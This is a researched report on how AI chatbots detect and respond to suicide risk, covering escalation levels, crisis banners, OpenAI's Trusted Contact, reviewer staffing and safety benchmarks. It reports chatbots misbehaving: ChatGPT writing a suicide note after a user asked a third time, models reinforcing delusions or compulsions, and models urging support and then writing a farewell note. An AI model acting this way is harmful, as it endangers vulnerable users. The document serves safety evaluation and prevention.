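| Check-in | Asks what the user means, and asks directly about suicide if that is still unclear | The user confirms suicidal thoughts, or avoids the question while other signs remain | The user's explanation fits the rest of the conversation |
| Resources | Acknowledges the disclosure, shows helplines, helps the user choose someone to contact | The user mentions a plan, an intention or a recent attempt | The user has support, and no new signs appear by the next day |
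| Restricted conversation | Discusses only safety, coping and getting help, and drops any role-play | The intention persists, or the user can't say how they will stay safe | The user denies any intention when asked directly and has a plan for staying safe |
| Human review | A trained person reads the conversation | The reviewer finds a serious and near danger | The reviewer closes the case |
| Outside contact | Alerts a chosen contact, a therapist or an emergency service | (Highest level) | Someone has reached the user, and a later check-in finds no new danger |

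Users don't have to pass through every level. Someone who intends to die tonight should see emergency numbers at once and go straight to a restricted conversation and human review. For the student, a check-in is enough at first, and a false alarm would mean only one unnecessary message.

The system should require more evidence to lower its level of response than to raise it, or it will keep switching back and forth. A user's denial of being in crisis is weak evidence on its own. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users of the peer-support app Koko whose posts had been flagged as possible crises by its classifiers and moderators. About 18% replied that they weren't in crisis and Koko had misclassified them. Among these users, 41% of those who answered a follow-up some hours later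 said they had used a crisis service. Some may only have been curious, but others had probably played down their situation.

### The dispute over hard stops

A hard stop ends the generated conversation and shows a crisis number. Its main advantage is predictability, because the text is fixed and a user can't change it by asking repeatedly. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. According to Chatterjee, the chatbot twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one when she asked a third time. A system that stopped generating text after her first request could not have written the note.

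The clinical objection to giving someone a phone number is that it doesn't amount to a safety plan, which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as a written document that a clinician and patient develop together. It lists warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the patient's surroundings safer. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, in which a "warm handoff", where a provider personally connects the patient with further care, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. That evidence supports having one person introduce the patient to another, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could make the introduction equally well.

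Ending a conversation suddenly may also hurt the user. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a scripted refusal can feel like rejection to someone who has just opened up, and cites users who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the model it tested tended to withdraw from users who revealed risk factors over the course of a conversation. Users who get this response could easily learn to reveal less.

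Blocking certain content instead of ending the whole conversation resolves much of the dispute. The system can always refuse to write a suicide note or give dangerous information, while still asking the person what has happened and who could be with them. A model that keeps talking can still say something harmful, so a small company that can't measure how often this happens has good reason to end the conversation with a carefully written message. A company with a well-tested model has much less reason to do so.

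Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Participants ranked six possible responses to an explicit suicidal disclosure. They most favoured acknowledging the person and then showing standard crisis resources, which they ranked above showing the resources immediately. They were divided on connecting the user to a human at once, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

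On average, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year preferred resources or a handover to continued conversation by 1.30 ranks, compared with 0.54 among those with such thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. The people at highest risk were therefore close to neutral on average, rather than opposed to outside help. Participants ranked replies to an imagined disclosure, so their answers don't show which reply would keep someone safe.

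### Whether people use crisis banners

Search engines have shown helpline notices for years, and the evidence for them is discouraging. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed ten months of searches on Bing and Google and found no association between seeing a notice and later searches about suicide. Later searches are an indirect measure, though, because a person might call a helpline and still search again. People who ignore one offer of help may also accept another. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports that many people clicked on an advertisement offering help even though a hotline banner probably appeared above it, and that many then called the national hotline.

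Two randomised trials tested whether addressing people's reasons for avoiding help makes a difference. On Koko, everyone whose post suggested a crisis got a list of services. The software asked half of them how likely they were to use it, and only 22% answered "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could choose from a menu of common worries and read a short reply to each. For example, people who feared a police visit learned that crisis lines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases. Among the 41% of participants who responded to the follow-up, 49% of those assigned to the questions and 40% of those given only the list had used a crisis service. If none of the other participants had used one, the figures would be 21% and 16%.

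The Dutch suicide prevention helpline got a different result. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited people who had scored high on the helpline's online test for suicidal thoughts but didn't expect to contact it. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then read a message that addressed their reason, and half read standard advice. At the end, 33% of those who read the tailored message used a direct link to the helpline, compared with 36% of those who read the standard advice, which was no detectable difference.

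These results are compatible because both Dutch groups answered the question about their reluctance and got the direct link, whereas Koko's comparison group got only the list. Asking the question and making contact easy may therefore matter more than the wording of the answer. Fewer than 10% of the Dutch test's ordinary users go on to the page about contacting the helpline, which also suggests that the link helps. However, trial volunteers may be more willing to click.

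The evidence for chatbots comes from people's recollections. Varadarajan and colleagues found that 89% of participants recalled a chatbot suggesting professional or crisis support, but these suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional or a trusted person. Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. This may partly be because chatbots are more likely to suggest a friend or relative to users who have mentioned one, and those users have someone to contact.

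In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental-health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, but 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. Only four had been actively suicidal, so most of the others may not have thought a helpline was the right place for them.

There is weaker evidence that interruptions discourage disclosure. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was frustrated that the chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline, and went to sleep without calling. Of the Koko users who were unlikely to use the services, 43% didn't want anyone to call the police. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody would look after a husband with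 Alzheimer's during a hospital stay. Such fears could make people hide their thoughts from a chatbot too, but these studies did not compare what users disclosed with and without an interruption.

### When the user declines help

A graded response has to plan for refusal, because most people will not call the first helpline number they see. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each recommendation of outside help, up to ten times. All 17 chatbots recommended help, almost always in their first reply, but they differed widely in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.

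Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from doing so. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in fewer than 1% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five model lines where Nepal and colleagues compared two versions, the newer one gave up sooner.

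Ajmani and colleagues recommend a "bridge conversation", in which the chatbot helps the user choose a person to contact, work out what to say and plan when to say it. If a student can't face confiding in their mother, for example, the chatbot could ask whether anyone else would be easier to tell and help write a two-line message to an aunt. This fits the survey evidence on suggesting friends, but a trial would have to show that it increases contact. Ajmani and colleagues caution that a bridge conversation may not suit someone who needs immediate help.

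### Anthropic's banner and protocol

Anthropic keeps the conversation open and shows a crisis banner beside it. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner offers helplines from the directory of ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, and links to a safety-planning tool from the nonprofit Koko that takes about five minutes. Users can dismiss the banner without affecting their account. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines or Koko, so a user who contacts a helpline has to explain their situation again to someone new.

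Anthropic would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone, but after the banner appears, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, Claude models kept asking about the user's safety but rarely repeated a referral after the user refused one. A user who dismisses the banner and declines Claude's first referral might therefore get no further offer of outside help for two hours, even if the danger grows. The tests left out Anthropic's system prompt, so Claude may behave differently on the company's website. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting the banner return early when a user's statements become more serious.

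Anthropic's published protocol, of the kind California law requires for companion chatbots, covers training, detection, referral and evaluation. Automated detection applies to Anthropic's consumer app, so another company that builds a companion on Claude would need its own. Staff who receive a report from a user or a third party assess how specific and imminent the risk is, but the protocol doesn't set out what they may do next. It also has no published severity levels, so outsiders can check that a banner appears but not whether the company's response becomes stronger as the risk increases.

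### How OpenAI's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI went a step further in May 2026 by adding a route to a person the user already knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

1. An adult user opts in by naming one other adult in the settings.
2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature is inactive until they do.
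3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text or app notification. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It contains no chat details or transcripts.

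The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Most missed cases will probably come from the first two steps. OpenAI told Chatterjee that adoption was good but gave no numbers, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 20% of 1,000 users in serious danger have an active contact, the software detects 80% of those users, reviewers confirm 90% of the detected cases, and 70% of the contacts respond in time. The feature then reaches about 101 people. Raising detection to 90% would add 13 people, while doubling enrolment would add 101. Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention researcher, points out in Chatterjee's report that enrolled users can avoid the feature by using a different account.

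Human review should prevent many mistaken alerts, but some will get through. A contact who could read the conversation might see that the user was discussing the plot of their novel, whereas one who receives only a brief notification has to take it seriously. Leaving out the transcript is still better, because an unnecessary phone call does less damage than exposing months of private conversation. But after a mistaken alert, the user may remove the contact or stop confiding in the chatbot.

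The contact can also be the wrong person to alert by the time a risk is detected. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 40% of respondents had turned to AI after distress in a relationship or a loss. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with. Choosing one's own contact is safer than having an app choose a parent or partner, but someone who was safe when chosen may not be safe months later. The advance notice gives the user a chance to object, but it would be more useful if ChatGPT also asked whether the contact was still safe and offered an alternative. Some users would then block a warranted alert, which seems acceptable in a voluntary system. Without that option, people in difficult relationships have good reason not to enrol.

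A review that takes an hour is quick enough when someone is getting worse over an evening, but too slow when they may act within minutes, so ChatGPT must still direct users to crisis lines and emergency services during the review.

### When a user confides only in the system

Chatterjee reports that Sophie Rottenberg was living with her parents in the months before she died in February 2025. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, had helped her find a therapist. She had also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and their exchanges run to nearly 1,800 pages. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbot praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line.

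Nothing on that list was wrong, but it left Rottenberg to do everything herself. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the bullet points made the list easy to ignore. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for the report, would have started by asking about the thoughts, including when they first came that day and what had happened just before. She would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Whiteside thinks the chatbot did not recognise the shame that kept Rottenberg silent.

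The system should have graded its response to the risk. When the user mentioned suicidal thoughts, it should have stopped playing Harry, because a user who believes she already has a therapist has less reason to talk to the real one. It could have offered to help her write two sentences to read aloud at her next appointment. Repeated disclosures over several months should have raised the level of concern, even if each conversation seemed calm. The system should have refused the first request for a suicide note outright and referred the conversation for human review.

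The hardest part is deciding what the reviewer could do next. Trusted Contact didn't exist at the time, and someone who was hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her might never have named a contact. Wilcox would like a trained person to join such conversations and ask what is going on. This would give the user human help without informing her family. But a stranger might then read what she wrote, and the company should make that clear before anyone confides in the system.

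Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to other people and might still be alive. Nobody can establish that for one person, and surveys haven't settled the general question. Varadarajan and colleagues found that AI was the only support for 16% of their participants, and that 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They could not determine whether AI had replaced other support or filled a gap. Either way, the system is sometimes the only one able to notice a risk, and it should then bring in another person.

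### How many reviewers it takes

Human review of a large service requires many reviewers. Suppose a service has one million conversations a day and flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000, for review. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 417 hours, which fills about 52 eight-hour shifts with no breaks. If reviewers spend six and a half hours of each shift reading, the service needs about 64 reviewers a day. Clinicians can supervise every message in a small trial, but at this scale even five minutes on every conversation would take more than 10,000 shifts a day.

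With a one-hour target, when flags arrive matters as much as how many there are. The 5,000 flags average 208 an hour, and one reviewer can handle 12, so 18 reviewers on duty could keep up if flags arrived evenly. If late evening brings twice the average, 417 arrive in an hour and 18 reviewers clear only 216. After one such hour, a new case waits about 56 minutes to be opened, and after two, nearly two hours. Keeping up with the peak takes 35 reviewers at a time of night when few people want to work.

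Companies can reduce the reviewers' workload, but each method has a drawback. A stricter threshold that flags half as many conversations halves the shifts but misses some people in danger. Reviews can be shorter when there is little to read. Koko's moderators returned their judgements in 77 seconds on average, but they were reading short posts, not long conversations. Koko also had three people judge each uncertain post independently, which protects against one reviewer's mistake but would raise the 52 shifts to 156.

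ChatGPT is much larger than this example, with more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, about 1.35 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Spending five minutes on each person would require about 2,800 full-time reviewers. Trusted Contact needs far fewer because it covers only enrolled users and serious concerns, but this also leaves out most of the people who might need it. Whatever limit a company sets on human review, its chatbot should never let a user believe that a person is reading the conversation when nobody is.

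## Testing with scripted and simulated users

Before release, a developer can have artificial users talk to the whole system, including its safety layer, and count its mistakes. A scripted user sends messages written in advance. Every version of the system gets the same messages, which makes comparisons fairer, but the script continues as planned even after an excellent reply. A simulated user is a language model playing a role. It can react to the system's replies, but it varies from run to run and may not behave like a person.

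### A test plan

A plan for the companion app that received the student's "I'm done" could pair each risky case with a harmless one that looks similar:

| Test | Risky case | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | The user states a suicidal intention | The user says a deadline is killing them |
| Long conversation | The user grows more hopeless over 40 messages | The user complains about a boss for 40 messages |
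| Several sessions | The student gives away a guitar on Monday and writes "I'm done" on Wednesday | The student sells the guitar to buy a better one, then writes the same |
| Language and age | A teenager discloses suicidal thoughts in slang, or in Spanish | A teenager exaggerates in the same slang or language |
| Failed component | The input check crashes just before a disclosure | The input check crashes during small talk |
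| Part switched off | All the risky cases again, without one part of the layer | All the harmless cases again, without the same part |

The developer has to report results for both the risky and the harmless cases, because an app could avoid missing any risk by showing a crisis number after every message, or avoid all false alarms by never intervening. For the risky cases, the main figure is the number of end-to-end failures, meaning cases that every part of the layer missed or left without the intended response. For the harmless cases, the developer should count unnecessary banners separately from unnecessary messages to a parent.

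Tests over several sessions also need a comparison without a crisis. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a scripted crisis interrupts the simulated user's ordinary chat in two of the three conditions. The user never explicitly returns to the crisis in one of these, but brings it up again in the other, sometimes to commit to a next step such as seeing a therapist. The design also tests whether the assistant accepts the user's unsupported claim to have recovered. The control condition has no crisis, so a developer can tell whether an assistant's later caution is a response to the crisis or how it usually behaves.

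Testing a safety layer with parts switched off shows what each part contributes, which testing only the complete layer does not. Suppose 70 of 200 risky scripts end in failure when the chat model has no safety layer, 30 with only the output check, 7 with only the input check, and 6 with both. The output check prevents just one failure beyond those the input check prevents, but it is a good backup because it would prevent 40 if the input check crashed.

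Some of the test cases should stay secret. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful for testing once developers train models on it. A high score may then mean only that the model has learned those prompts.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose the system handles all n risky cases correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

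(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n limit comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean cases, the failure rate could still be 1%, or 100 failures in every 10,000 risky conversations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean cases. For Anian's 233 constructed cases, 3/n gives the 1.3% limit. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

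The cases also have to be independent. If a developer makes 300 cases by rewording ten scenarios, and the system handles every wording of a scenario the same way, the test has only ten independent cases. If none of the ten fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%.

The limit applies only to cases like those tested. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. In results published in May 2026, six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation. A test of only explicit statements would have missed this weakness, however many statements it included.

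The same formula applies to false alarms, but the developer needs far more test cases because harmless messages are so common. If 3,000 harmless messages cause no false alarms, the false positive rate could still be 0.1%, which is high enough for false alarms to outnumber correct flags on a service like ChatGPT.

### Users who get worse in stages

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 turned each case into five new scenarios for each of 24 demographic groups, 2,160 in all. The user's messages in each scenario followed a clinical model of how the condition progresses, from early signs to a crisis.

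In this study from November 2025, the researchers ran every scenario with GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Sao10K Euryale, for a total of 157,054 turns. After excluding the opening turns that only set the scene, they used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 74,022 replies (53%) as improving the situation, 14,093 (10%) as neutral and 51,693 (37%) as making it worse. A clustering algorithm then sorted the harmful replies into fifteen failure patterns in four broader categories. Developers can use such a list to choose remedies, because a reply that validates a delusion needs a different correction from one that overlooks a crisis.

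The 37% does not estimate how often chatbots harm people, because all the scenarios came from cases that had ended badly and the figure pools four very different models. The turns all derive from 18 cases, so their number makes the evidence look more varied than it is. The user's messages also appear to have been written in advance, so the user would have deteriorated however well the chatbot replied.

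A more serious weakness in the grading is that GPT-5-mini received a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation, because the researchers wanted each turn judged independently. The study examined gradual deterioration, but its grades could not reflect whether a comforting reply was the first of its kind or the tenth in a row.

### Varying vulnerability and intent

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a framework that combines five user vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six user intents, such as seeking agreement with a belief or permission for a risky act. For example, a user with depression might play down suicidal thoughts and keep inviting the chatbot to agree that they don't need help.

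In the February 2026 version, a language model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An AI judge scored individual turns and whole conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

Average risk was highest for users with psychosis or mania. It was lowest for those with obsessive–compulsive disorder, who generally got safe replies but could get dangerous ones when they sought closeness with the chatbot or help with a risky action. Of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least concerning behavior and Grok 4 the most. Newer models were safer than older ones, except among the Grok models.

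Risk tended to build over several turns, and it rose fastest with mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues explain this as a loop in which supportive replies strengthen the user's problem. For example, a user afraid of contamination asks for reassurance, feels better when the chatbot gives it, and soon asks again, so a series of kind replies maintains the compulsion. The study also found trade-offs between kinds of risk, so a developer who measures only the total could reduce one kind and increase another without noticing.

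*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. According to the University of Oxford, replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer, which is a reason to check replies from the start, before a pattern has formed. The university warns that the results do not show how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke them.

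### VERA-MH

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Its developer is Spring Health, a company that provides mental-health care. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, describe two AI helpers. One plays a user with a particular level of risk and a particular way of disclosing it, and talks to the chatbot under test. The other grades the conversation using a rubric that clinicians and academic experts wrote. The current rubric has five parts:

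- detecting a possible risk
- confirming it, for example by asking directly
- guiding the user to human support
- communicating effectively
- keeping safe boundaries.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier version against clinicians' judgements. The scores were stable when the researchers changed the AI judge, but clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well they conveyed the intended level of risk. If a simulated user who is meant to be at high risk sounds only mildly upset, the chatbot may lose points for a reasonable reply.

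In 2026, Bentley and another group of colleagues applied VERA-MH to ten general-purpose models, and *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care. These are rubric scores, not percentages of users who were told about a helpline. The results suggest that better detection alone would leave a large weakness in these models.

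### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Rein and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI, found the same weakness with a different test. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages for 718 English conversations, most of them three messages long. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria, such as naming a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted most of the lists, and clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many more. Three AI judges vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion, and more important criteria carry more weight in the score.

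The researchers tested 25 models and published the results in October 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%, and its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 84.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. Muse Spark 1.2 also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across all models. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and a statistical adjustment for length moved Muse Spark 1.2 to seventh place. The adjustment is probably too harsh, because a safety plan takes many words, but few people in a crisis want to read 747 words.

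The models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help:

| Share of criteria met | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

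The last row matters less than it seems, because the drafting software automatically added this kind of criterion to every list. Removing these criteria did not change the ranking.

Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for resources 35.3% of the time. Nix (2026) appears to report this finding in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, an October article for TIME whose summary says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". But in a sample of 200 conversations where the model recognised the crisis and missed a resource criterion, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. Models therefore failed to suggest any human help in only about 2% of the conversations in which they had recognised the crisis.

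The scoring rule also makes the gap larger because it counts only the final reply, so a chatbot that gives a helpline number and then moves on can fail. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had offered help earlier but did not repeat the offer at the end. Some users would have needed the reminder, while others would have found it annoying.

A test plan needs to cover filters as well as replies. For example, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts, and the evidence suggested that a content filter somewhere between the model and the testers was the cause. Blanks occurred in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. The filter seems to have reacted to agitation rather than danger. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given these blank replies the top score.

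The filter also distorted the comparison between versions. Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than Fable 5 (71.6% against 69.4%) because it left fewer users without an answer. On the conversations that both versions answered, its answers were slightly worse, scoring 72.6% against 74.9%.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic published scores for several models around the time it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately to situations involving suicide or self-harm, except in the second row, which shows needless refusals.

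| Test | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Harmless single requests refused | 0% | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Long conversation | 56% | Not given | 78% | 86% |
| Recovery in mid-conversation | 36% | Not given | 73% | 91% |

The models had almost the same safety scores on single messages, but Opus 4.1 failed in 44% of the long conversations and Opus 4.5 in 14%. Even Opus 4.5's failure rate was ten times as high as for single messages. The long conversations tested more behaviors, including whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so length may not fully explain the higher failure rates.

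For the recovery test, Anthropic had a newer model continue real conversations in which an older Claude model had sometimes responded badly. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. They are closer to real use than an invented script, though people who send feedback may not be typical users.

A similar test used older conversations in which Claude may have been too agreeable. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select only bad conversations, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushing back, which users could find excessive. A developer that maximised this score could produce a chatbot that argues with people who are thinking clearly.

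Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without its system prompt, so they measure the model rather than the complete product. Anthropic also both trained the model and decided what counted as appropriate, as OpenAI did for its before-and-after scores. This helps to explain why Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on Anthropic's tests, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.4% on DistressBench a year later. Anthropic assessed whether a reply was appropriate, while Rein and colleagues counted how many of the clinicians' specific requests it fulfilled.

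### How reliable the judges are

Most large tests depend on AI judges because nobody can carefully read 157,054 replies. Rein and colleagues checked their panel of AI judges against three clinicians on 75 of the 718 conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.64), and the panel agreed with individual clinicians more closely (0.73). The panel combines three votes, which cancels out some individual errors, so its higher agreement doesn't mean it is more expert than the clinicians.

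The clinicians agreed in about 90% of cases on whether a reply contained suitable resources, but in only 75% on whether it recognised the distress. This may be because some wanted the chatbot to name the danger, while others accepted a reply that acted on it. When the same clinicians rated single replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.03), so Rein and colleagues dropped these ratings.

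This result is a reason for caution about any study that grades the overall safety of each turn, as both simulation studies above do. In the February version of SIM-VAIL, two AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.9, but two models can make the same mistakes. The published version has better support because the University of Oxford reports substantial agreement between the automated scores and clinicians. The SIM-VAIL judge also had descriptions of the lowest and highest scores, which may have made its task clearer.

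A judge's strictness affects the scores too. When Rein and colleagues used three different AI judges, the ranking hardly changed, but scores fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points. A company that required a score of 70% for release could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on the judges. Rankings are more reliable than scores, as long as the differences between models are large.

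Rare failures cause a further problem. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones. It will report a harm rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. If the developer knows the judge's recall and false positive rate, the true rate is

(reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

In this example, the estimated failure rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. If the developer assumed a false positive rate of 2.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would be 0.4%. When failures are this rare, people should review every reply that the judge marks as harmful, along with a random sample of the rest.

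A judge also needs specific criteria. In a follow-up, Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own failed replies beside a reply that met the criterion it had missed. The models usually picked the reply that met the criterion when they were given its wording, but mostly preferred their own when they weren't. A developer who asks a model only which of two replies is better may therefore get a judge that overlooks the same problems as the chatbot.

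### Simulated users who are unlike real ones

Language models tend to write in complete, well-organised sentences, and a simulated user who explains their distress clearly is easier to help than a real one. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tries to avoid this problem in tests of how chatbots treat teenagers. Clinicians wrote the course of each conversation, and the software prompted the simulated teenager to send short, casual messages in everyday words. Four clinicians then compared two candidate models for the role, without knowing which model had written which messages, and their ratings led to the choice of GPT-5.6 Terra. They assessed only ten conversations and judged which model sounded more like a teenager. This comparison helps in choosing between two simulators, but real teenagers' messages would be a better standard.

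The criteria for a good reply must also depend on the user's age. On DistressBench, the average score was 70.7% for users under 18 and 71.0% for adults, but the criteria did not require different resources for minors. The similar scores therefore don't show that the models treat both groups equally well, since an answer that suits an adult may be wrong for a child who is afraid of a parent. The test is also only in English and is based on American crisis services. A developer in another country would need local clinicians to write new cases, because translating the messages would leave the American helplines in the criteria.

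The nonprofit Transluce used patterns from real conversations to make its simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce then simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour in dozens of models. This approach protects privacy, but outsiders can't check how well the patterns represent the original chats.

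In the August 2026 results, leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Replies increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour, as when a model urged the user to seek support and then wrote the note. A grader that checks only whether a reply mentions a helpline would pass that reply, so a test has to score the help and the harm separately.

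## Evidence from trials and real use

Tests with artificial users can expose a fault before release, but they can't show how often real users run into it or whether the safety layer helps them. Evidence on those questions is scarce. For a review published in May 2026, Olisaeloka and colleagues searched seven databases for studies of generative chatbots built for mental health. They found 21, most of them prototypes or small early trials.

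### Many safeguards, little monitoring

Developers put most of their effort into the model itself. Twelve of the 21 studies fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on selected material such as counselling transcripts, and nine used prompts to control what the chatbot said. Only five placed the model inside a larger system of filters, risk classifiers or fixed rules.

Human oversight was much less common. Olisaeloka and colleagues name seven systems that had some, which ranged from clinicians supervising every reply to researchers only keeping in touch with participants. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Several had no crisis plan beyond general advice to seek help elsewhere.

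The largest gap in the evidence is on adverse events, which in a drug trial are any harms to a participant's health during the study, whether or not the drug caused them. Only two of the 21 chatbot studies formally tracked adverse events: the trial of Woebot, with its four undesired replies, and the trial of a chatbot called Therabot. None of the 21 defined the term. The lack of reported harm in the other 19 is weak evidence of safety, because most of them had no systematic way to find harm. Five studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, who most need a safety layer.

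Commercial products may be safer or more dangerous than these systems. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that companies may use safeguards they never describe in a journal.

### A trial with clinicians watching

Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot on 210 US adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the app and put the other 104 on a waiting list. According to the trial's registration, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, the researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues also list severe depression as a reason for exclusion.

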